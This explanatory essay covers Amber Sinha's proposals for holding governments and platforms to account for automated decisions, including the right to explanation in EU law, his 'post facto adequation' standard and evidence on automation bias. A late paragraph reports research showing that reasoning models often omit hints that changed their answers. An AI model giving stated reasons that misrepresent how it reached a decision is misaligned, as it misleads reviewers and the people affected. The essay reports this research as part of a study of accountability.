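# Amber Sinha on accountability for automated decisions by governments and platforms

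## Opaque decisions and the limits of a right to explanation

Amber Sinha is an Indian lawyer and researcher who studies how people can hold governments and companies to account for decisions that software makes about them. He studied at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore and was executive director of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, until June 2022. From 2022 to 2024 he was a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, where his work on the project "Knowing Without Seeing" looked for kinds of transparency that put comprehension ahead of access to information. His first book, *The Networked Public*, came out in 2019, according to *Amber Sinha*, his profile page at Tech Policy Press, a magazine where he is a contributing editor. In *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based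 network of civil society groups, announced that he would become its executive director in the last quarter of that year.

Lenders, welfare offices, police forces and online platforms use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets credit, whose claim looks fraudulent and which posts come down. The person affected usually sees little beyond the result. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring the operator to disclose something about the system or to explain it. Sinha thinks disclosure or explanation alone does little for that person. His standard, which he calls post facto adequation, would let a machine's inference inform a decision only if a human can independently reach the same conclusion from the available information.

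### What disclosure is for

*Towards Algorithmic Transparency* (2020), a policy brief by Radhika Radhakrishnan and Amber Sinha for the Centre for Internet and Society, sets out the case against relying on disclosure. Google and Facebook, which run systems of the kind it discusses, supported the work.

They begin with the legal idea of reasoned explanation, which requires whoever decides to give the parties the relevant information in a form that helps them challenge the outcome. On this view, transparency is valuable mainly because people need some understanding of their surroundings to choose for themselves, and need information to use their other rights. In their example, a citizen may not get much use out of a right to free speech if there is no published way to complain about a breach of it.

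Radhakrishnan and Sinha's main evidence that disclosure can fail comes from privacy law, which assumes a rational reader who studies how a company will use personal data and then makes a meaningful choice. They object that no data on how people actually behave supports this assumption. That is a sweeping claim, and they cite earlier legal scholarship for the problem without measuring anything themselves. But their conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even a user who reads every word of a notice may have no way to stop a company from combining datasets or to correct what it infers from them, and without such means of redress, the information does little to help her.

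Sinha has since given transparency a slightly higher standing. In a solo essay for the Mozilla Foundation dated 31 January 2024, he borrowed the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between primary virtues, which concern the goals people pursue, and secondary virtues, which concern how they pursue them. He placed transparency somewhere between the two. He worried that if transparency were purely a means, anyone who asked for information might have to show each time that releasing it would serve some policy goal. He would rather presume that more public information is better than less, all else being equal. He therefore favours disclosure but objects to treating it as enough.

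### Three sources of opacity

Machine learning makes the older problem worse because a training process derives the system's rules from data, instead of a programmer writing them. Radhakrishnan and Sinha list three reasons why outsiders may be unable to follow the result: the operator may deliberately keep the system secret, the model may be a black box that is too complex to follow even when open to view, and reading it may take specialised skills that most people lack. These problems call for different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and an expert can read code for someone who cannot, but neither remedy makes a complex model simpler.

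The brief draws on Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity and a 2018 article by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas to explain the difficulties peculiar to machine learning. A model is *inscrutable* when people can inspect it but its rules are too numerous or complex for anyone to work through mentally from input to output. It is *non-intuitive* when people cannot say why the statistical relationships behind its rules hold, even if they can read the rules. Publishing more of the model does not make it more intuitive, because people still lack a reason that connects the pattern to what they know about the world.

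Their example is a model for predicting complications from pneumonia, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the model, patients who also had asthma appeared to do better than patients who did not, the opposite of what doctors would expect. People with asthma habitually monitor their breathing, so they tended to notice pneumonia early, and hospitals regarded them as high-risk and treated them faster. This quick care led to the better outcomes, but the model did not represent these events.

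Suppose that 20 in 100 asthmatic patients would develop complications under ordinary care, but rapid treatment cuts this to 5. Among other patients, 10 in 100 develop complications. A model trained on hospital records will correctly predict that asthmatic patients have the lower risk. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who can wait, it will make the asthmatic patients wait, and their complication rate will rise back towards 20, because the prediction was accurate only while they received rapid treatment.

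Radhakrishnan and Sinha describe the model as "wrongly correlating" the two conditions, which is not quite right. The correlation was real, but it would have been a mistake to read it as a fact about asthma. The case, described in Caruana's *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also supports interpretable models as much as it counts against opaque ones. People could see the odd relationship, compare it with medical knowledge and find its cause. In an opaque model, the same pattern could have gone unnoticed among thousands of others.

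### Building for explanation, or explaining afterwards

Designers who take an ex ante approach make a model interpretable from the start, for instance by limiting the number of inputs or the size of a decision tree. Those who take a post hoc approach leave the model unchanged and produce an explanation after it is built, such as a ranking of the features that counted most in a particular decision. According to Radhakrishnan and Sinha, constraints at the design stage can reduce accuracy, while post hoc methods preserve accuracy but let designers put off thinking about whom the system might harm.

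American credit law is their best example of the first approach. Two statutes require lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons, such as an income too low for the loan. This encourages lenders to use *monotonicity constraints*, which guarantee that the output moves in only one direction as a given input rises, so that extra income can never lower a score, for example. The lender can then measure how far each of the applicant's details falls short of an ideal application and report the largest shortfalls as its reasons. The duty to explain has changed which models a lender can sensibly use, which is more than most disclosure rules achieve.

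Post hoc methods can still expose flaws in a model that accuracy figures alone don't show. Researchers examined how two highly accurate programs recognised horses in a library of images. One relied on the animal's features, while the other relied on a few pixels in the bottom left corner, which turned out to be a copyright tag on the horse pictures.

### The right to explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Radhakrishnan and Sinha interpreted this right as mainly requiring the operator to reveal the system's general logic. They objected that such an explanation may not help anyone contest a specific unjust decision. For example, a loan applicant might learn that a lender's model uses age, address and income, but be no closer to showing that its assessment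 of her was wrong.

This was a fair reading of the law in 2020, when it was unsettled. The leading authority is now the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), which answers much of the objection. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied also showed that she had very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

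The Court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. The operator must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It saw the right as existing mainly so that people can use their other GDPR rights to express their point of view and contest the decision, the same purpose that Radhakrishnan and Sinha give to transparency.

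The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret.

The 2020 objection is out of date as a description of the law, but it still partly holds as a doubt about what explanation achieves. CK could learn that a different address would have changed her score and still not know whether her address had any bearing on her ability to pay €10 a month, which is the problem of non-intuitiveness again. Her case also took a very long time. An Austrian federal court ruled in her favour in October 2019, the Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling although the agency had told her nothing more, and the Court of Justice gave its answer in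 February 2025. Much of the trouble seems to have come from a company keeping its method secret, with little sign that the model was too complex to understand, and the law can do most about opacity caused by secrecy.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it.

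Article 86 is most useful where people and automated systems both contribute to a decision. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can count as such a decision if it plays a determining role in the outcome. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, gives the example of a public body whose algorithm picks out suspected fraudsters for officials to investigate. Many such arrangements fall outside the GDPR right but could fall within Article 86. One weakness, according to the same piece, is that operators can argue that their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and so is not high-risk, in which case they owe no explanation under the Act.

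Most of the AI Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But this year legislators postponed the rules that classify systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services as high-risk, and these will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of it before then.

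### Critics and defenders

Other scholars have raised similar doubts. Edwards and Veale argued that a right to explanation in the GDPR was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harms, including in some of the well-known cases that had prompted calls for such a right. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), whose title Sinha's Mozilla project reverses, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned the assumption that seeing inside a system means understanding it or being able to govern it. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen criticized post hoc methods in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). These methods often fit a simpler model to the original model's outputs, and the simpler model's reasons need not be the ones that produced the decision. If they are right, an operator could satisfy a request for an explanation with a plausible account that doesn't reflect how the decision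 was made.

Defenders of the right mostly accept that explanation is a means to other ends, but argue that it is a necessary one. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that someone with a right to correction needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted. BEUC wants the Court's reasoning in the Austrian case to govern Article 86 as well. It also wants operators to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse. A consumer could then take what she learned to a regulator.

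BEUC's position is closer to Radhakrishnan and Sinha's than it looks. Its proposals tie explanation to complaint and redress, and Radhakrishnan and Sinha criticized the lack of that link in 2020. The two sides disagree about systems that nobody can explain well. BEUC's remedy is a better explanation, while Radhakrishnan and Sinha would restrict or prohibit such a system until someone produces evidence of an adequate solution.

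That difficulty is greatest with large neural networks. Radhakrishnan and Sinha point out that even the designers of such a model often do not fully understand how it arrived at a decision. Researchers still cannot fully explain how the most advanced models work. A welfare office that based its decisions on such a model could not promise claimants a full explanation of those decisions. It could still tell them which changes in their data would have altered the result, at least where it could rerun the case.

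### Sinha's views on what AI can do

Sinha has also been sceptical about AI's powers. In a January 2024 essay, he called fears of human extinction from AI over-inflated. He was responding to a survey of more than 700 researchers, half of whom put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. He described AI systems as "essentially statistical models" running on very large quantities of data, and complained that the fears drew attention away from more prosaic harms. Sinha (2025) went further in *Examining the Technical Critique That May Pop the AI Bubble*, written that November. He cited research suggesting that language models rely on large collections of statistical shortcuts, and an Apple paper in which reasoning models did very poorly on complex problems. He suggested that the way developers train these systems might always leave them without understanding,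 even with more data and computing power.

His claim that models perform poorly on complex problems was already doubtful when he made it. In July 2025, four months before his article, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Models have become more capable since. However one defines understanding, it is not fair to say that the best systems perform poorly on complex problems. These results do not settle how likely extinction is, but they make it harder to dismiss the question on the grounds that the systems are "essentially statistical models".

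His argument about accountability does not depend on any of these views. It concerns whether a person can contest a decision, and a claimant rejected by a highly capable but opaque system is no better able to do that than one rejected by a crude system. But because his standard admits only conclusions a human can reach independently, it will exclude more correct answers as machines improve.

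## Independent human review of a machine's decision

Sinha's alternative to explanation, post facto adequation, goes back to a talk about police work. In January 2019 he spoke at FAT/Asia, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at the University of Hong Kong, and in a 2022 essay for the Mozilla Foundation he recalled presenting the idea there. The programme, Digital Asia Hub's *FAT/Asia* (2018), lists one talk by him, with his colleague Hans Varghese Mathews, on sentiment analysis in criminal investigations. This software estimates people's attitudes from what they write, and the talk, according to its title, was to analyse its "scrutability for juridical purposes".

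"Adequation" means that once the machine has drawn an inference, a human analysis has to match it. Radhakrishnan and Sinha called the idea retrospective adequation in 2020. Three essays that Sinha published in January and February 2024 contain the same requirement without using either name. He was writing an open-access publication on the standard during his fellowship, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*.

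### How the review works

The system first flags an inference for a person to review and supplies information about it. Sinha suggests providing the input data, the kind of model and the factors that probably informed the result. The reviewer then applies what he calls "analogue modes of analysis", the ordinary methods of an official or expert, such as reading the documents and applying a rule to them. The machine's conclusion may inform the decision only if the reviewer can reach it this way, however accurate the model has been in other cases.

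The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the machine's answer, which doesn't require understanding the model. An explanation instead describes how the machine got its answer, and a machine can reach a well-supported answer by a faulty method. The program that recognised horses by a copyright tag would pass review every time, because the reviewer would see a horse in the picture. The pneumonia model would fail as soon as a doctor asked why an asthmatic patient should wait. The standard can therefore protect a person in her own case and still leave a badly flawed model in use.

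Sinha does not make clear whether a human must review every decision or only be able to. In his 2022 essay, an inference may count if a human "is in a position to" reach the same conclusion, which a regulator could test on a sample of cases before approving a system. But he also wants anyone involved with the system to be able to demand the matching human analysis, and his legal argument concerns the reasons for each decision. This suggests that someone has to carry out the review every time, which would cost far more.

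### Two cases

Radhakrishnan and Sinha use hate speech as an example. A platform's software marks a post for removal, and a moderator reads it, considers the context and applies the legal rules on hate speech. She doesn't need to know why the software flagged the post, because she can read it herself and people already judge what words mean. If she agrees with the software, the platform can tell the user which passage broke which rule, and the user can answer, for example, that he was quoting someone to criticize them. Radhakrishnan and Sinha concede that many other uses of opaque models don't allow this kind of check.

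A welfare claim is harder. Suppose a city pays a benefit to people with monthly incomes under €1,200, and a claimant declares €900. The city's system marks her claim for refusal and lists a €400 bank deposit, a shared address and two late forms as the likely factors. An officer then reviews the file. If the deposit was wages, her income was €1,300, and the officer reaches the same result as the machine by applying the rule. The officer can then explain in the refusal letter that the city counted the deposit as wages, which put her €100 over the limit. She can contest that by showing the money was a loan from her brother. If the loan agreement had already been in the file, the officer would have calculated her income as €900 and could not have adopted the machine's conclusion.

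Now suppose the system instead predicts that she will fail to report a pay rise next year, because people with similar records often did. No document in the file would let the officer reach that conclusion about her, so the city could not refuse her on that basis. It is less clear whether the city could open an investigation. Radhakrishnan and Sinha view systems that mainly flag material for human review more favourably, but an investigation can itself do harm, and Sinha's essays don't address whether the decision to start one needs its own matching analysis.

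### The argument from administrative law

Sinha takes the standard from administrative law, which controls how public authorities use their powers. In the first Mozilla Foundation essay, he compares legislators handing decisions to agencies whose workings outsiders can barely follow with people now handing decisions to machines. Courts have spent a long time working out what agencies owe the public, and he would start from their answers.

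The answer that matters most to Sinha is the duty to give reasons, which he discusses in the Mozilla Foundation's *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency II*. Common-law judges were slow to impose it. Sinha retells the story that Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, advised a colonial governor with no legal training never to give reasons, because his judgments would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be wrong. English courts later required reasons in some circumstances, such as when fairness called for them or a decision looked aberrant. The usual justifications are practical: officials decide more accurately when they must write down their reasons, and courts find it very difficult to review a decision without them. Sinha adds that people subject to the state's power deserve to know why it has acted against them.

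An official must also base the decision on relevant considerations. Sinha gives the example of the two boys who murdered two-year-old James Bulger when they were ten. The Home Secretary considered public petitions when he set their term at 15 years, and the House of Lords overturned his decision because the petitions were irrelevant. Courts are much less willing to review how much weight an official gives each relevant factor. This is a problem for machine learning, because most of what a model learns is how much weight to give each input. An authority could show that every input was relevant without explaining how the model weighs them, which is the part nobody understands. Sinha therefore asks for more than a list of inputs, including some causal link between the predictors and the decision. The cases he discusses don't clearly require that much.

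Officials with discretion must use it and may not follow a policy blindly. In the Mozilla Foundation's *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency, Part III*, Sinha extends this rule to "an algorithmic feed". He worries that details are lost when an authority turns a person's circumstances into data, and he expects the reviewer to notice what is missing.

Post facto adequation follows fairly directly from these rules. An authority that uses an opaque model must still issue a speaking order, which is an order that states the reasons for the decision. The model cannot supply those reasons, so an official must, and they are genuine only if she actually reached the conclusion herself. Her reasoning then becomes the legal basis of the decision, and the model only shows her where to look.

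### Recorded reasons in Indian law

None of the three essays cites an Indian judgment. Sinha relies mostly on English cases and notes parallels in other common-law countries. Indian case law would have supported his argument better, because it states the duty more broadly and in language close to his own.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of India's *S.N. Mukherjee vs. Union of India* (1990). An army officer had petitioned against the findings of a court martial, and the Court had to decide whether the Chief of Army Staff and the central government owed him reasons for rejecting his petition. It held that an authority exercising judicial or quasi-judicial functions must record its reasons unless a statute expressly or implicitly exempts it. The officer still lost because the Army Act contained such an exemption. A legislature could similarly exempt an agency from giving reasons for automated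 decisions, subject to the constitution.

Later judgments come closer to Sinha's argument. In *Shukla & Brothers* (2010), the Supreme Court of India said that an authority "must apply its mind" and give its reasons in its order. In *Kranti Associates* (2010), summarised by SCC Online (2022), the court said that recorded reasons restrain arbitrary power, including administrative power, and reassure people that the decision-maker relied on relevant grounds and ignored extraneous ones. The court also rejected "rubber-stamp reasons", a phrase that fits an official who signs whatever the computer recommends.

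The duty to give reasons has limits. The Supreme Court of India (1991) held that a superior who rejects a civil servant's complaint about adverse remarks on his record need not give reasons unless some rule requires it. But in 2012 the Court called it settled that authorities should record reasons "even in administrative matters", as quoted in a later High Court order on Indian Kanoon. A welfare claimant would have a good argument that she is owed reasons, but she could not assume that every administrative decision requires them.

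### What to disclose, and on what conditions

In his first essay, Sinha asks four questions about any disclosure: why someone wants it, what the operator should reveal, when, and to whom. The welfare claimant wants disclosure so that she can contest the refusal. She needs the rule, the items the officer counted and the officer's reasons, and she needs them with the letter, while she can still appeal. Details of the model may be more useful to an expert acting for her. Sinha looks for information that the authority can produce without unnecessary burden and that the recipient can use for her purpose, so he would not demand full disclosure here.

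Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, ask similar questions but tie the answers to how accurate a system's proxies are and how its errors are distributed. They also argue that operators who cite trade secrecy, or the risk that people will game the system, are often protecting themselves. Sinha's questions are less useful to a regulator deciding which systems to deal with first.

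In his second essay, Sinha says a public authority may delegate discretion to an algorithm only if the system can meet clearly defined transparency goals, which the authority can frame as a duty to provide reasons. If the system is too opaque for that, it must flag enough information for a human to verify its inferences independently, and the human must make sure that the considerations behind them are relevant. Simple models such as decision trees can come with explanations before anyone uses them, and Sinha suggests requiring this in the contract with the supplier.

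The third essay applies most of this to high-risk private systems. They must be interpretable enough to meet the duty to give reasons or, failing that, flag the same information for independent assessment. Designers must also provide for a supervisor inside the operation who can verify the decisions. Sinha admits that the public-law reasons for these duties do not hold for private companies. He relies instead on the power of companies that decide what people may say online or whether they get health care and credit. That power is a reason to regulate them, but it does not give a reviewer a standard for judging their criteria. A welfare statute defines what is relevant to an officer's decision, whereas a private lender largely chooses its own criteria. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a refusal followed the lender's policy without asking whether the policy was fair. The essay's list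 of conditions has no separate test of relevance.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Sinha used the draft EU AI Act to show how legislators might adopt his standard. Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret their output. He pointed out that researchers disagree on what interpretability means and proposed to fill the gap with the duty to give reasons. He preferred Article 14, on human oversight, because it states what the overseer must be able to do, including overriding the system, without prescribing a technique.

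The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, keeps both article numbers but replaces the draft's "users" with "deployers". Both words mean the organisation that operates the system, so Article 13 helps the welfare office interpret its software and gives the claimant nothing directly. Her right to an explanation is in Article 86. The draft Article 52, which Sinha criticized for requiring disclosure only that an AI system exists, is now Article 50.

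He also expects a lot of the EU AI Act, whose structure Kaminski (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, traces to Europe's product-safety regime. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs, while public authorities supervise the protection of rights, with little direct enforcement by the people affected. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret and override an output, but it does not generally require them to reach the same conclusion themselves first.

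Article 14(5) is the exception. An operator of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can lift this rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. This rule is very nearly post facto adequation, and it applies where that standard works best, since a person can compare two faces without knowing how the software matched them.

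This year's postponement to December 2027 also covers Articles 13 and 14 for welfare, credit and the other listed high-risk uses. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Cooper, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *EU AI Act Update*). There is therefore little practice under either article to learn from.

### Do reviewers think for themselves?

The standard fails if the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions from what was presented as an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82%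 to 46%. All of the radiologists had the complete image and the training to read it, so they could have formally met Sinha's standard.

Human oversight may not remove discrimination either. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

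In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how readily people in the Netherlands followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. In three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants, they found no greater deference to the algorithm. This is evidence against the idea that officials defer more to machines than to people, but it doesn't show that the officials judged independently, which Sinha's argument requires.

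Sinha has a reply in the third Mozilla Foundation essay, where he says that reviewers must be trained in the judgment expected of administrators and have the power to override the system. Both seem necessary, but the mammography result suggests that expertise alone is not enough. The order in which reviewers see the material may matter more. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong advice when they were made to think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the advice, than when they were shown an explanation alongside it. Sinha's procedure gives the reviewer the inference and its likely factors at the outset. It would probably be safer to give her only the file at first, have her record a provisional conclusion, and then show her the machine's.

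### Cost, hidden patterns and invented reasons

If an agency makes a million decisions a year and each review of this kind takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 250,000 hours, or about 156 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each. If the agency refuses one claim in ten and reviews only refusals, it needs about 16. Sinha comes closest to discussing this in a footnote to the second Mozilla Foundation essay, where he says that requiring a human in the loop raises serious questions about businesses built on automating the work. He seems willing to accept that some of them would not survive. He does not estimate the cost or say whether an agency could limit the review to refusals.

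The standard also excludes models that are useful because they find what people cannot. Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network that could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with high accuracy, which eye doctors had not known was possible. No reviewer could have reached that answer from the photograph, although anyone could have checked it against the patient's records. Radhakrishnan and Sinha acknowledge that machine learning is valuable for finding such relationships, but Sinha's essays do not cover what to do when the standard would exclude a correct finding.

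Sinha could narrow the rule. His 2024 conditions refer to verifying an inference, which is sometimes much easier than reaching it: a person can check a proof she would never have found. A good trial might be enough to verify a medical prediction. A welfare refusal is different because entitlement depends on rules that legislators wrote for officials to apply, and a pattern that no official can connect to those rules is not a lawful ground for refusal. The objection is therefore serious in medicine but quite weak in the setting Sinha's legal argument comes from.

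Language models raise a problem that he does not address. They can write fluent reasons for any decision, and those may not be the reasons that produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for newer models may well differ. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard researcher interviewed in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, asks how a human can turn a black box's output "into a decision that they can stand behind".

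A reviewer who works from the original documents has some protection, since the standard does not depend on the model's explanation of its decision. But Sinha's list of material to flag includes the likely factors, and a reviewer in a hurry may read a persuasive paragraph about them and stop there. The reviewer could also ask a language model to draft her own reasons. The file would then contain a good speaking order but would not show whether anyone had thought about the case.

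### Is a general explanation enough?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, because human decisions are often opaque too. This objection has some force against demands to reveal an algorithm's inner workings, but less against Sinha, who asks for the recorded reasons that administrative law already expects of officials. Those reasons may also be rationalisations, but a claimant can at least check them against the case file.

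Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, disagree with him more directly. Writing about American government, they distinguish fishbowl transparency, which lets the public see what officials are doing, from reasoned transparency, which requires officials to justify it. They argue that neither demands anything close to total transparency, and that an agency can meet its legal duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. On this view, the law does not stop agencies from responsibly using an inscrutable algorithm, and the public keeps the benefit of more accurate decisions.

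Coglianese and Lehr's account works well for an agency's choice to adopt a model. A tax authority that uses one to decide which returns to audit can reasonably justify the practice by saying what the model is for and how well it performs. The account works less well for the welfare claimant, who would learn that the city has an accurate system but not that a €400 deposit decided her case. The US Supreme Court expected more than that in *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), where it said that when the state takes away a benefit someone already receives, the decision-maker should state the reasons and indicate the evidence relied on. Sinha's essays do not mention Coglianese and Lehr, but he quotes an English test that reasons must let the reader understand "why the matter was decided as it was". Under that test, a general description of the software would not be a sufficient answer to her on its own.

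## Thresholds, audits, impact assessments and bans

Most regulators couldn't demand an independent human analysis of every automated decision, so they need a way to choose which systems to examine closely. Radhakrishnan and Sinha propose four questions for this. If the answer to any is yes, the operator must be more transparent, and if no adequately transparent solution is available, the regulator should restrict or prohibit the system.

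### Four questions about a system

The first question is whether the people who use the system differ from the people it affects. When a university scores application essays with software, the software's mistakes harm the applicants. When a sales team uses sentiment analysis on reviews of its own products, mistakes mostly harm the team itself, and Radhakrishnan and Sinha would have regulators hold back in such cases. They make an exception for users with little power. Indian cotton farmers, for example, use phone apps to detect pests early. The farmers are both the users and the people affected, but a farmer misled by an app may have no lawyer or political organisation to take up his complaint.

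Next, they ask whether the system models human behaviour, a test they interpret broadly. Indiana automated its welfare decisions to cut costs, and nobody set out to model behaviour. But they argue that the system ended up profiling and punishing the poor as a category, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*.

They also ask whether harm is likely or would be severe. An aircraft's autopilot rarely fails, but a failure could be bad enough to justify scrutiny. Regulators should look for independent research on how a system affects underserved communities and check whether its designers involved the people it targets. Eubanks adds two tests: whether a tool gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it targeted people who were not poor. Where there is too little evidence to judge, Radhakrishnan and Sinha want stricter regulation.

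The remaining question is whether independent human review is unavailable. The other questions come from *AI in India*, a 2018 policy agenda by Sinha, Hickok and Basu for the Centre for Internet and Society, which does not include this one. *AI in India* also urged more caution when the user was an agent of the state, such as a police officer, than when the user was a farmer receiving weather alerts. The 2020 version looks instead at the gap between the user and the person affected, so it also covers private companies.

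These questions would flag most harmful systems, but also a great many harmless ones. A film recommender predicts what viewers will like, so it models human behaviour. The sales team's sentiment analysis also gets a yes, because it infers people's attitudes, although Radhakrishnan and Sinha use that example to argue for restraint. In practice, a regulator would have to rely almost entirely on the question about harm to separate harmful systems from harmless ones. Radhakrishnan and Sinha also don't say how much extra transparency each yes requires. The questions are a reasonable way to decide which systems deserve a closer look, but a regulator would need something else to rank them.

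### Reasons built into the model

A regulator that wants more transparency has to choose a method. Radhakrishnan and Sinha use credit scoring to illustrate one of them, ex ante design. To put numbers on their example, suppose a lender awards up to 100 points and approves loans at 60. An applicant earns one point for every €100 of monthly income, up to 40. She starts with 30 points for debt and loses one for every €500 she owes. She also earns six points for each year in her current job, up to 30.

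| | Applicant | Points | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,500 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Debt | €5,000 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | | 59 | 100 | 41 |

The lender refuses the loan and reports her largest shortfalls, too little income and too much debt, as its reason codes. The monotonicity constraint makes these reasons dependable. Without it, a rise in income to €1,700 might reduce her score if the few past borrowers with that income happened to default. But she can't learn from the codes that another €100 a month would have got her the loan.

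Radhakrishnan and Sinha describe a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as inherent in machine learning. In their account, linear regression is easy to interpret but less powerful than deep learning, which is opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more from being able to interpret the models, which helped them find and correct problems in the data.

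Other evidence mostly supports Rudin for this kind of data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited margin. It also reviews a study of public-policy uses, which found no direct trade-off but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Credit and welfare records are usually this kind of data, so a lender or welfare office that defends a black box as more accurate should have to show how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. The trade-off is more plausible for images and free text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks designers can still make those models partly interpretable.

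If an operator lacks the resources for both ex ante and post hoc methods, Radhakrishnan and Sinha recommend prioritizing ex ante design because it makes designers consider potential harm before and during the design process. Their argument is about incentives, but ex ante design may take more resources than post hoc methods. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods across 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model as small as possible took significantly longer to train.

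Rudin points out that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person reading it can't tell whether hers is one of those cases. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three common post hoc explanation techniques on 32 datasets and found that the quality of the explanations did not always correlate with how well the model predicted.

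Interactive tools let people change the inputs and see how the output changes. Radhakrishnan and Sinha cite the US government's College Scorecard, which lets students compare universities on the factors they care about, such as cost or debt. They strongly recommend such tools when the user is also the person affected, but expect them to be less effective when the user is someone else. In a complex model, the effect of one input may depend on many others, so someone experimenting with the tool could form too simple a picture of how the model works.

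### What an outside audit can find

Radhakrishnan and Sinha strongly recommend audits for all deployed AI applications, whatever the answers to the four questions. But they call audits "a necessary but insufficient approach", because an auditor often sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Their main example is *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014), a study of Google's advertising. Google's Ad Settings page showed users what Google had inferred about them and let them change it. The researchers' program, AdFisher, ran simulated users through randomised experiments and compared the ads they received.

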